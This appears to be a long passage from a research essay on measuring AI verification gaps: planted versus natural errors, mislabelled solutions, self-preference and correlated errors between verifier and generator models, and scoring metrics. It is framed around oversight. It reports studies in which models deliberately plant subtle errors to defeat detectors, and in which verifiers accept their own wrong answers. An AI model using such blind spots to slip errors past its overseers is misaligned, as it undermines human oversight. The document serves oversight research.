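If stronger models make subtler mistakes by accident, they may also plant subtler ones on purpose. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 each plant errors in machine-learning papers accepted by a major conference. Each error had to undermine one of the paper's claims. Five models then read the altered papers and each listed up to ten suspicious passages per paper. The table gives the share of papers for which each model's list included the planted error.

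| Model searching for errors | Errors planted by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Errors planted by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 44.0% | 30.9% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 39.3% | 28.3% |
| Grok 4 | 25.9% | 19.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 25.0% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4% | 13.6% |

All five found GPT-5's errors less often. GPT-5 was also the best at finding errors, so this looks like good evidence that more capable models plant subtler errors.

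The two sets went through different filters. Each planting model threw out errors it considered too easy, then searched the altered papers and threw out any it found. This left 468 of GPT-5's 9,154 errors (5%) and 1,287 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 4,025 (32%). A stricter filter leaves harder errors even if both models start with the same mix. Xi and colleagues mention both explanations and leave the question open. Putting both sets through the same filter would help settle it, ideally with errors in the same papers, since the final sets cover 448 and 265 papers, with only partial overlap.

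Human reviewers judged 53 of 59 sampled Gemini errors and 57 of 59 sampled GPT-5 errors valid. The rest mostly restated assumptions or limitations already in the paper. There is little reason to flag those, so they probably lower the detection rate more for Gemini's set than for GPT-5's, and they don't explain the difference between the two sets.

Planting errors also complicates the count of false alarms. *FLAWS* uses published papers partly because they should contain fewer mistakes of their own. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), which planted 150 errors in 30 documents, counts any other finding as a false positive, even if it identifies a real defect that was already there. A stronger verifier probably finds more of these defects, so this scoring would make it look less precise than it is.

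#### How realistic planted errors are

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) collected both natural and planted errors in *FindTheFlaws*, and experts confirmed what was wrong. The medical errors are mistakes that language models made naturally. Experts wrote the flawed solutions to the graduate-level science questions, and models planted the errors in a set of theorem problems. The best model correctly described 80% of the medical errors, 69% of the science errors and 87% of the theorem errors. So planted errors aren't always easier to catch, though the three sets differ in subject as well as origin.

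The hardest errors to catch in the collection are in arguments that reach the right conclusion. Given a program and an argument about whether it works, the best model identified the flaw in 77% of arguments with a wrong verdict, but only 40% of those with a right verdict and a faulty explanation. Human experts agreed with the reference explanation only 26% of the time on the second group, so some of the models' failures may reflect disagreement about what the flaw is.

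Simulated errors can look realistic and still cover a narrower range than real ones. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), annotators took 84% of the AI-written submissions for human work and rated the errors in them as more plausible than those of real students. But 46% of the AI's errors were in the logic of conditions and 22% were at boundary values, while 28% of the real submissions had errors that fitted none of the categories. A verifier that did well on the simulated errors might never have been tested on the messier ones.

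*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) trained models on planted multiplication errors that covered nearly all the mistakes the models made naturally, but the models still didn't learn to correct themselves. The experiment concerns training, not testing, but it is a reason not to assume that a planted error has the same effect on a model as an identical natural one.

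Han goes further and argues that detection should be measured only on the generator's own errors, because a verifier can be excellent on random mistakes and still miss the ones its generator tends to make. This is the right way to estimate how many errors will get through in practice, but it doesn't suit comparing verifiers over time, because the generator's errors keep changing. A frozen collection of natural errors is a reasonable compromise. It gives every verifier the same realistic errors, though it gradually stops representing what current generators get wrong. *Verification Mirage* (2026) uses such a collection to test verifiers on medical images, with wrong answers from six models and each answer's source hidden.

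### Right answers with flawed reasoning

Natural errors need labels, and the easiest way to label a solution is to compare its final answer with a key. This marks a solution correct even if it reaches the right answer through invalid reasoning. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of simplifying 16/64 to 1/4, the correct answer, by crossing out the sixes.

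In *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), mathematicians looked for errors in solutions by twelve Qwen and Llama models, including solutions with the right final answer. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share that contained errors rose steeply with problem difficulty. The last column of the table is calculated from that share by subtraction.

| Problem set | Level | Right answers with a flawed solution | Measured recognition rate of a verifier that judges the reasoning perfectly |
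|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade school | 3.5% | 96.5% |
| MATH | Competition | 18.8% | 81.2% |
| OlympiadBench | Olympiad | 32.2% | 67.8% |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad | 51.8% | 48.2% |

A verifier that never made a mistake would therefore seem to reject half of the correct solutions on the hardest set. This casts some doubt on Zhou and colleagues' finding that verifiers are worse at recognising correct solutions to hard problems. They labelled solutions by the final answer, took some of their problems from the same benchmarks, and told verifiers to identify any mistakes. Some of the apparent false rejections on hard problems may therefore be correct objections to bad reasoning. They found solving mistakes in 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections, so many of the others could be objections of this kind.

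The models in *ProcessBench* are old, and stronger ones reason more soundly. Mang and colleagues collected 32 questions on which a small model had reached the right answer only through flawed reasoning. On these questions, the reasoning was flawed in 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers, 8 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 27, 11 of Claude Sonnet 4's 26 and 12 of o4-mini's 25. Because the questions were chosen for this problem, the rates are weak evidence of how common it is elsewhere. They do suggest that final-answer labels are more accurate for stronger generators. If so, a careful verifier's recognition rate would rise with generator strength even if the verifier treated all generators alike.

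A right answer can be a much weaker sign of valid reasoning on Olympiad problems. *Brains vs. Bytes* (2025) found that models often reached the right answer to such problems without a valid argument. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports, apparently from the same study, that only 12.5% of the right answers from OpenAI's o1 came with a fully correct solution, and none of DeepSeek R1's did.

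Nearly every solution with a wrong final answer contains an error, so final-answer labels are mostly correct for those solutions. But the detection rate leaves out solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning, and the results from Sun and colleagues and from *FindTheFlaws* suggest that verifiers miss those flaws most often. A detection rate based on final answers therefore probably overstates how well a model checks reasoning.

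### Errors that the labellers miss

Expert labels avoid this problem but introduce others. Zheng and colleagues had three mathematicians check each solution, and added up to two more when the first three disagreed. Annotators hesitated when they were unsure of the right approach, so they were also given reference solutions. Zheng and colleagues dropped about 30% of all solutions because no three of the five annotators gave the same verdict. Among the Omni-MATH solutions they kept, the first three annotators had agreed on 80% of the correct ones but only 48% of the flawed ones.

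Those 30% probably include many of the subtlest errors. Zheng and colleagues also removed fewer than 1% of solutions because their answers disagreed with the key although the experts had found no mistake. Some of these may have had a wrong key, and others an error that nobody noticed. Both steps make the remaining labels more trustworthy, but they also limit the benchmark's errors to ones that people can agree on, which tends to make verifiers look better than they are.

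Labels from graded proofs also depend on a cut-off. Naik and colleagues used olympiad proofs scored from 0 to 7 and counted only a 7 as correct. When they also accepted a 6, balanced accuracy changed for most verifiers, because proofs with minor gaps moved from the incorrect group to the correct one.

#### The direction of the bias

A labeller who misses errors doesn't necessarily distort the detection rate. If the misses had nothing to do with which errors the verifier catches, the remaining errors would be a smaller but fair sample. The distortion depends on how much the two overlap. Assuming that the labeller never marks a correct answer wrong:

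> measured detection rate = true detection rate × (share of the verifier's catches that the labeller also catches ÷ share of all errors that the labeller catches)

If the labeller and verifier share blind spots, the labeller does better on errors that the verifier catches than on errors in general. The fraction in brackets is then greater than one, and the measured rate is too high.

Suppose a weak generator makes 60 obvious and 40 subtle errors, and a strong one makes 10 obvious and 40 subtle. The verifier rejects 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones. The labeller catches every obvious error and half of the subtle ones, including all those the verifier rejects.

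| Generator | Errors the verifier catches | True detection rate | Errors the labeller catches | Measured detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 54 + 8 = 62 | 62 of 100, or 62% | 60 + 20 = 80 | 62 of 80, or 78% |
| Strong | 9 + 8 = 17 | 17 of 50, or 34% | 10 + 20 = 30 | 17 of 30, or 57% |

Both measured detection rates are too high, and the rate for the strong generator is inflated more. So detection appears to fall by 21 points when it actually falls by 28.

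The same labels can hide progress by verifiers. Suppose the weak generator also produces 100 correct answers, of which the verifier accepts 90. A better verifier also accepts 90 but rejects all 100 errors, which raises true balanced accuracy from 76% to 95%. The labeller missed 20 of the errors, so the labels show 80 wrong answers and 120 correct ones. The old verifier accepted all 20 missed errors, which the labels count as correct decisions, while the new one rejects them, which the labels count as false alarms. Measured balanced accuracy therefore rises only from 85% to 87.5%, an improvement of about three points instead of 19.

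Some evidence suggests that people and models share blind spots. Sun and colleagues also tested 195 people, who were close to chance at noticing a missing step in a solution, and all the models did poorly on those flaws too. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted several kinds of error in reasoning about images and found that omissions, which leave nothing on the page to object to, were the hardest for both human readers and six AI models. GPT-4o made this kind of error in the problem about Paul and Jesse's primes when it left out the case in which both choose 2.

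Labels from another AI model may share even more errors with the verifier. In *Verification Mirage*, models were more likely to accept a wrong answer if they had produced it themselves, even after allowing for how lenient each verifier was and how convincing each generator's errors were. If the labeller and the verifier are the same model, or closely related ones, errors that fool one will probably fool the other. Some models also grade generously. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which covers university-level proofs, the human consensus figure was 67.7%, compared with 72.2% for DeepSeek-V3 and 90.2% for Llama 4 Maverick.

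### Machine-checked proofs as labels

A proof assistant is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from its rules. It rejects subtle gaps as reliably as obvious ones, and neither fatigue nor a confident tone affects the result. Its labels would therefore be free of the blind spots that people and language models share, at least for the proof as formally written.

The formal statement still has to mean the same thing as the original problem, and the program can't check that. *FormalRx* (2026) used a language model to alter correct formal statements so that they no longer matched the problem. Of about 70,000 altered statements, 56,000 still compiled, meaning that the program accepted them as well-formed. A valid proof of the wrong statement would get a "correct" label, and someone would have to read the statement closely to notice the mismatch.

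A failed check is also weak evidence of a mistake in the reasoning. *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (2026) examined why a program-verification tool rejected formal descriptions written by language models. It classed only 6% of the errors as theoretical, 23% as errors of syntax or type, and 71% as practical problems with getting the tool to accept the work. Counting every failure as a wrong answer would fill the detection test with sound reasoning written in bad formal code.

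Checking single steps is more practical than checking whole solutions. *ProofGap* (2026) turns individual steps from written solutions into formal statements to prove. With eight attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 each proved 87.9% of the steps, but only 21.4% and 13.9% of the complete exercises. All five general-purpose models proved at least 97.1% of the shortest steps, but even the best proved only 65.7% of the longest. A benchmark that keeps only the steps a model can prove will therefore contain too many easy ones, much as *ProcessBench* leaves out the solutions on which experts disagree.

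Measuring a detection rate requires wrong answers above all, and reliably labeling an answer "wrong" requires a formal disproof, such as a counterexample. Some errors are easy to disprove this way. For example, a program can refute GPT-4o's claim that an even sum requires two odd primes by trying 2 + 2. A true step that doesn't follow from the previous ones has no counterexample, so it has to be labeled by checking whether the stated argument proves it.

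## Choosing the verifier: the same model, a fixed one, or every pairing

People usually measure a verification gap to answer one of three questions. A developer who wants a model to filter its own training data needs to know whether the model can check itself, so each model should judge its own answers. A company that relies on one overseer, human or AI, needs to know whether that overseer can keep up as the models it supervises improve, so one fixed verifier should judge answers from a series of generators. A team choosing between two verifiers needs to know which one catches more of a given set of errors, so both should judge the same answers. For the same group of models, one of these comparisons can show a decline while another shows rapid progress.

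### One grid, three trends

Suppose three models, at levels 1, 2 and 3, all solve problems and all check each other's answers. The chance that a verifier at level *v* rejects a wrong answer from a generator at level *g* follows this formula:

> log-odds of detection = 0.5 + 0.8*v* − 1.0*g*

The odds of detection are the chance of rejecting a wrong answer divided by the chance of accepting it, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. Log-odds of 0 mean a 50% chance of detection, +1 means about 73%, and −1 about 27%. When verifier 2 checks generator 3, the log-odds are 0.5 + 1.6 − 3.0 = −0.9, so the verifier rejects 29% of the generator's wrong answers.

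| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 | Generator 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier 1 | 57% | 33% | 15% |
| Verifier 2 | 75% | 52% | 29% |
| Verifier 3 | 87% | 71% | 48% |

Across verifier 2's row, detection falls from 75% to 52% to 29% as the generator gets stronger, which looks worrying for oversight. Down generator 2's column, detection rises from 33% to 52% to 71% as the verifier gets stronger, which suggests that verifiers are improving fast. When each model checks its own answers, detection declines slowly, from 57% to 52% to 48%. All three descriptions of the grid are correct, but the decline in self-checking isn't evidence that checking ability is falling, because each step up in verifier level adds 0.8 to the log-odds of detection.

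On the diagonal, *v* and *g* are the same number, so the formula shrinks to 0.5 − 0.2 × level. The slope of −0.2 is the verifier effect minus the generator effect, and any other pair of effects with the same difference gives exactly the same scores:

| Verifier effect per level | Generator effect per level | Each model checks itself | Verifier 2 checks generators 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 57%, 52%, 48% | 57%, 52%, 48% |
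| 0.8 | 1.0 | 57%, 52%, 48% | 75%, 52%, 29% |
| 2.0 | 2.2 | 57%, 52%, 48% | 91%, 52%, 11% |

Stronger models are no better at checking in the top row and much better in the bottom one, but a paper that reported only self-checking would print the same three numbers for both. The direction of the trend doesn't show how much better stronger models are at checking either. If the verifier effect stays at 0.8 and the generator effect is 0.6 instead of 1.0, self-checking rises from 67% to 71% to 75%. The decline becomes an improvement only because errors get subtler at a slower rate, while the verifiers' advantage over one another stays the same.

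Testing more problems makes the estimate of −0.2 more precise but doesn't split it into its parts. One additional row does split it. Detection falls by 1.0 per level with the fixed verifier and by 0.2 along the diagonal, so the verifier effect must be 0.8. A team that has self-checking scores for ten models could therefore run nine more pairings instead of the 90 needed to complete the grid. This shortcut works only if nothing besides the two levels affects detection.

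### When the verifier resembles the generator

A model may be especially bad at catching its own mistakes, because whatever misled it the first time may mislead it again. We can represent this in the grid by subtracting an extra 1.0 from the log-odds whenever a model checks its own answers. Self-checking scores then fall to 33%, 29% and 25%, but the slope is still −0.2 per level. If the penalty instead grows with capability, from 0.5 to 1.0 to 1.5, the scores are 45%, 29% and 17%, and the slope is −0.7. The self-checking slope is therefore the verifier effect, minus the generator effect, minus the growth in the penalty per level.

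Similarity between verifier and generator can also distort the fixed-verifier comparison if the verifier is one of the generators. With a constant penalty of 1.0, verifier 2 detects 75% of generator 1's errors, 29% of generator 2's and 29% of generator 3's. Detection seems to drop sharply and then level off, although generator 3's errors are subtler than generator 2's. The figure for generator 2 is low because verifier 2 is checking its own answers. A researcher can avoid this distortion by choosing a verifier from outside the series or by reporting the verifier's score on its own answers separately.

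Averaging each verifier's results over "all the other models" creates the opposite problem, a false self-checking penalty. In the original grid, which has no such penalty, verifier 1 detects an average of 24% of the other two models' errors, verifier 2 detects 52%, and verifier 3 detects 79%. Much of that rise comes from the pairing, since verifier 1 checks the two strongest generators and verifier 3 checks the two weakest. When each verifier is averaged over all three generators, the rates are 35%, 52% and 69%. A researcher who compared the rise from 24% to 79% with the decline in self-checking from 57% to 48% would probably conclude that strong models are unusually bad at detecting their own errors.

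### Checking oneself, relatives and strangers

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* compares these settings using 37 open models from seven families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The nine datasets include Sudoku, matrix multiplication, grade-school maths, common sense and graduate-level science. For the main comparison, Lu and colleagues had 21 fully trained models from the Llama3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek families check one another's answers. They averaged each verifier's results separately over its own answers, those of other models in its family, and those of models from other families.

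Models that were better at solving problems accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers and of wrong answers from other models in the same family, but a slightly smaller share of wrong answers from other families. Filtering improved accuracy least when models checked their own answers and most when they checked answers from other families. Better solvers gained no more from checking their own answers than weaker ones did.

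Lu and colleagues attribute this to a bias toward familiar reasoning, but subtler errors could produce much of the same pattern. A strong model that checks itself must catch a strong generator's mistakes, and the other models in its family tend to be strong too. The cross-family average also has the imbalance described above. Qwen3 models are among the best solvers, and their errors count toward a Llama verifier's average but not a Qwen3 verifier's.

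The study may also understate the effect of family. Its DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek retrained on the output of its own reasoning model, R1. Three of the four families therefore have Qwen ancestry, and some of the "cross-family" pairs consist of closely related models.

Lu and colleagues directly measured how similar two models' solutions to the same problems were, using the three smallest models from each family, which gave 24 same-family pairs and 108 cross-family pairs. They compared the solutions by turning each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents what a text is about. Verifiers accepted more wrong answers from generators whose solutions resembled their own, both within and across families. But two strong models may have similar solutions because both are often right, so this measure can also reflect generator strength.

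A second measure better controls for how subtle each generator's errors are. It takes the probability that the verifier assigns to the generator's text and subtracts the average that all verifiers assign to that text. This in effect compares different verifiers of the same generator, so most of the differences in subtlety drop out. False acceptance still rose with likeness, more steeply across families than within them. The benefit of filtering fell with likeness across families but rose very slightly within them. Verifiers that assign high probability to most text and also accept most answers could still contribute to the correlation. The results are still reasonable evidence that likeness matters when the models come from different families, but weak evidence that small differences in likeness matter between models in the same family.

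The study also compares Qwen models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. This training raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. In both families, the trained models accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from checking themselves. But they became better at checking answers from other model families, and Qwen3 improved more at this than Qwen2.5.

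In self-checking, the training changed both the generator and the verifier, so the result can't show whether training made the models worse at noticing their own errors or left them with errors that are harder to catch. Lu and colleagues suspect that reasoning models gain little from self-checking because they already check their work while solving. The cross-family result is easier to interpret because the answers stay largely the same and only the verifier changes. It suggests that reasoning training improves checking ability, the opposite of what one would conclude from self-checking alone.

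### A model's own errors

Pairing every verifier with every generator can separate a model's bias toward its own errors from the subtlety of those errors. *Verification Mirage* does this for questions about medical images. Six models each judged all 20,394 wrong answers that the group had produced, for 122,364 verdicts in total. The statistical model adjusts for differences between verifiers and between generators, and includes a separate term for each verifier judging its own answers.

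This last term gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds of accepting a wrong answer rise when the verifier wrote it. The six ratios run from 2.32 to 8.53. If a verifier had a 50% chance of accepting another model's wrong answer, it would have a 70% chance of accepting a comparable one of its own at the lowest ratio and a 90% chance at the highest. On the scale of the worked grid, these are penalties of 0.8 to 2.1, so checking its own answers hurts a verifier about as much as checking those of a generator one or two levels stronger.

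A model might favour its own answers whether they are right or wrong. A smaller test with 1,200 answers, half of them correct, measured how much more often each verifier accepted its own answers than other models' answers, after adjusting for the same differences between models:

| Verifier | Odds ratio for its own errors, full grid | Extra acceptance of its own wrong answers | Extra acceptance of its own correct answers |
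|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 14 points | 13 points |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 36 points | 10 points |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 6 points | 13 points |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 13 points | 14 points |
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 19 points | 5 points |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 18 points | 8 points |

On average, models favored their own answers by about 18 points when those answers were wrong and 10 when they were correct. The difference is 7 points (95% confidence interval 2 to 12) and comes largely from Gemma. On the odds scale, no single model shows a clear difference. Much of the own-error effect is therefore general leniency, which leads a model to accept more of its own correct answers as well as more of its wrong ones. The loss in its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones is smaller and less certain.

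Some of this leniency is hard to avoid, because a model can approve its own mistake without recognising its own writing style. A model that misreads a scan as showing a fracture will answer "fracture", and will probably misread the scan the same way when it checks the answer. When the models retried the questions behind a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, without seeing those answers, they were right only 8% of the time. In 76% of cases they repeated the original error or gave an answer compatible with it.

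If an analysis doesn't control for which model generated the errors, a low self-checking score can look like a blind spot when it isn't one. On the olympiad proofs in *Hard2Verify*, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught fewer errors in its own proofs than in other models' proofs, and Pandit and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that models struggle to correct themselves. But Gemini's errors were the hardest to catch in general, which could explain the result without any bias. Gemini also accepted 93% of its own correct steps but only 85% of GPT-5's, which is better evidence of self-preference, although GPT-5's steps may be harder to follow.

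Self-preference also depends on the task, so an odds ratio measured on medical images shouldn't be applied to proofs or code. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) surveys earlier work and reports that self-preference is clearest when models score or compare the quality of free-form text. The study also tested whether four models resist fixes to their own drafts more than a fresh model would, when a program has confirmed that the fixes are correct. It found little or no extra resistance.

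### Do strong models share mistakes?

Choosing a verifier from another company should reduce the likeness penalty, but the benefit shrinks if strong models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance with three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and more options per question, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

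Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across companies. In the HELM regression, when two models of average accuracy from different companies both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are each one standard deviation above average, the figure is about 74%.

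Company names are also an unreliable guide to how similar two models are. A Google model and a Writer model, with no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured likeness in a way that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models agree often just because both are right, so they subtract the agreement expected by chance:

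> similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and both would pick the same wrong option on about 1%, so they would agree on about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their similarity is the excess agreement, 0.15, divided by the largest possible excess, 0.35, or about 0.42. The full measure also uses the probabilities that the models assign to each option.

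Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy. The calculation assumes that independent models fail on random questions, so models that find the same questions hard will also look similar. But similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty isn't the main reason for the trend.

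Wrong answer keys are harder to rule out, because when a key is wrong, two strong models that both give the true answer appear to share a mistake. Both studies rely on benchmarks with fixed keys, so some of the apparent convergence in errors may be agreement on correct answers. Repeating both analyses on only the questions whose keys experts have rechecked would help test this.

#### Consequences for a fixed judge

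Goel and colleagues also had nine judges mark 39 models' free-form answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model got 51% of the multiple-choice versions of the questions right, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5-7B. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models more similar to itself, even after adjusting for their accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Higher marks can come from accepting more correct answers as well as more wrong ones, so these figures don't measure false acceptance alone.

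Kim and colleagues tested a simpler judge, which marks an answer correct if it matches the judge's own. Such a judge overrates weaker models because it counts shared mistakes as correct, and it overrates models related to it most. It underrates stronger models because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it got wrong itself. If one such judge graded a series of improving generators, their progress would look slower than it was.

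Pooling several models' answers doesn't necessarily solve the problem. On the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

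#### How much a different family helps

The value of a different verifier depends on its accuracy as well as its independence. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two verifiers both accept a false claim. If their false acceptance rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, then:

> both accept = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

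The product *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the rest comes from correlation. Suppose the verifier already in use accepts 20% of false claims, and someone wants to add another:

| Second verifier | Its false acceptance rate | Correlation with the existing verifier | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
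| Same family, more accurate | 15% | 0.36 | 8.1% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |

Using a second verifier from a different model family helps about as much here as reducing the second verifier's false acceptance rate from 20% to 15%. If the verifier from the different family is somewhat less accurate than one from the same family, most of the benefit disappears.

The two correlations in the table are averages from Gorbett and colleagues' tests of 15 open models with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activations instead of its text. Joint false acceptance was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of probe, it was slightly higher across families (8.9%) than within them (8.4%). Both models judged fixed claims that neither had written, so the results don't measure any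 preference a model may have for its own answers. They are a good reason not to expect much from changing the verifier's family alone, but they don't show that a model checks its own answers as well as another model would.

Reviews of whole documents also overlap more when they come from the same model. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, separate review sessions by the same model shared 52% to 62% of their findings, while sessions by different models shared 37% to 46%. Giving the same model different background information had no clear effect on the overlap. However, overlap also falls when one model reports more findings than another, so the lower figure for different models doesn't prove that they tend to miss different problems.

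### One set of answers, several verifiers

*ProcessBench* compares verifiers on a fixed set of maths solutions marked by experts. Each verifier has to name the first wrong step or say that there is none. Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it identifies the first wrong step and the share of correct solutions it passes, so the score is low if either share is low. Zheng and colleagues report average F1 scores of 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B, 61.2 for Qwen2.5-72B and 87.9 for o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model.

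Giving every verifier the same solutions doesn't remove the effect of similarity between verifier and solver. Qwen models wrote 2,334 of the 3,400 solutions (69%), including 254 by Qwen2.5-72B itself. Qwen2.5-72B scores 61.2 and Llama-3.3-70B scores 58.0, but only Qwen2.5-72B is checking solutions mostly from its own family. If similarity makes errors harder to catch, its real advantage is larger than 3.2 points. Solutions from a family unrelated to any of the verifiers would make the comparison fairer.

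In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) compared GPT-4 and GPT-5 on 800 of these solutions, half to grade-school problems from GSM8K and half to competition problems from MATH.

| | Flawed solutions with the first wrong step identified | Correct solutions passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, grade school | 4.7% | 91.2% |
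| GPT-5, grade school | 4.8% | 97.1% |
| GPT-4, competition | 10.0% | 72.9% |
| GPT-5, competition | 7.4% | 87.4% |

GPT-5 scores no better than GPT-4 at finding errors here, and both score very low, but the protocol is a more likely cause than the models. GPT-5's F1 scores are 9.2 and 13.6, whereas GPT-4o, a model between the two, scored 79.2 and 63.6 when Zheng and colleagues tested it on the full versions of the same problem sets.

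The most likely cause is the numbering of the steps. *ProcessBench* counts from 0, so its label for an error in the third step is 2, and a model that counts from 1 will call it step 3. This fits one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, in which the false claim is that sine is positive and cosine negative in the fourth quadrant, and the label is 2. GPT-4 quoted the claim and correctly explained the error, but placed it in step 3, so it got no credit. The label for a solution without errors is −1 however the steps are numbered, and scores on correct solutions are high, as we would expect if numbering were the cause.

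Not every failure fits this explanation. In another example, the label is 2 and GPT-4 answered 5, which would still be wrong after subtracting one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that exact matching can penalise a critique that finds the right problem in a neighbouring step, but they treat the low scores mainly as evidence that finding errors is hard. Their results are public, so anyone could subtract one from the step numbers and rescore them. It would also help to measure the detection rate, which is how often each model reported any error in a flawed solution, because it doesn't depend on step numbering.

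The solving scores look wrong too. GPT-5 was scored as solving only 30.5% of the competition problems, barely more than GPT-4's 29.8%, although it can write flawless proofs for much harder olympiad problems. Perhaps the scoring program rejected correct answers that were in an unexpected format.

This also weakens the study's main finding, that models judge solutions more accurately on problems they can solve themselves. On competition problems, GPT-5's judging accuracy was 70.5% for problems it had solved and 24.6% for the others. But nearly all the correct judgments were approvals of correct solutions, and easier problems probably have more correct solutions. The association could therefore arise even if solving a problem did not help a model find errors.

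## Choosing the score: how the generator's accuracy moves the result

Suppose a generator is right 95% of the time, and a verifier accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Discarding the rejected answers raises accuracy to 98%. But only 89 of every 100 verdicts are right, because on average the verifier rejects 9.5 correct answers and accepts 1.5 wrong ones. A verifier that accepts everything gets 95 right. Verdict accuracy therefore ranks a useful verifier below one that accepts everything, and the difference grows as the generator improves.

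Plain accuracy also makes checking ability seem to rise with solving ability. If a model accepts all its own answers, its judging accuracy equals its solving accuracy, so across a series of such models, the two rise together even though none of them checks anything. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* reports that judging accuracy rises with solving accuracy across models and across the nine datasets, and concludes that tasks that are easy to solve tend to be easy to verify. Some of that correlation would appear even if every verifier accepted everything. Lu and colleagues warn that judging accuracy is a poor guide to how much a verifier helps, and prefer to measure the improvement directly.

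### Absolute and relative gaps

Song and colleagues define the absolute gap as accuracy after filtering minus accuracy before. A generator that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so they also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement by the largest improvement possible. Lu and colleagues' "verifier gain" is also an absolute gap. It is the verifier's precision (the share of accepted answers that are correct) minus the generator's accuracy.

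Both gaps follow from three rates. Write *p* for the base rate, *t* for the recognition rate and *f* for the false acceptance rate. The verifier accepts a share *pt* of all answers that are correct and a share (1 − *p*)*f* that are wrong, so:

> precision = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

Subtracting *p* and putting everything over the same denominator gives *pt* − *p*(*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) on top, which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*). Therefore:

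> absolute gap = *p*(1 − *p*)(*t* − *f*) ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

> relative gap = *p*(*t* − *f*) ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The first three rows of this table apply the same verifier to three generators. In the last row, the verifier misses far more errors.

| Base rate | Recognition rate | False acceptance rate | Accuracy after filtering | Absolute gap | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 30% | 25% | 15 points | 17% |
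| 50% | 90% | 30% | 75% | 25 points | 50% |
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 96% | 6 points | 64% |
| 90% | 90% | 80% | 91% | 1 point | 10% |

In the first three rows, the absolute gap rises and then falls, while the relative gap rises throughout. With the weakest generator, the verifier accepts nine correct answers and 27 wrong ones out of every 100, so the accepted pool is mostly wrong. The strongest generator makes very few errors for the verifier to remove. Someone who plotted the absolute gap would report that checking works best for middling generators, while someone who plotted the relative gap would report that it keeps improving, though the verifier is the same in all three rows. Song and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen-2 models on grade-school maths with one of the verification prompts, where the absolute gap is largest at 1.5 billion parameters but the relative gap keeps rising up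 to 72 billion.

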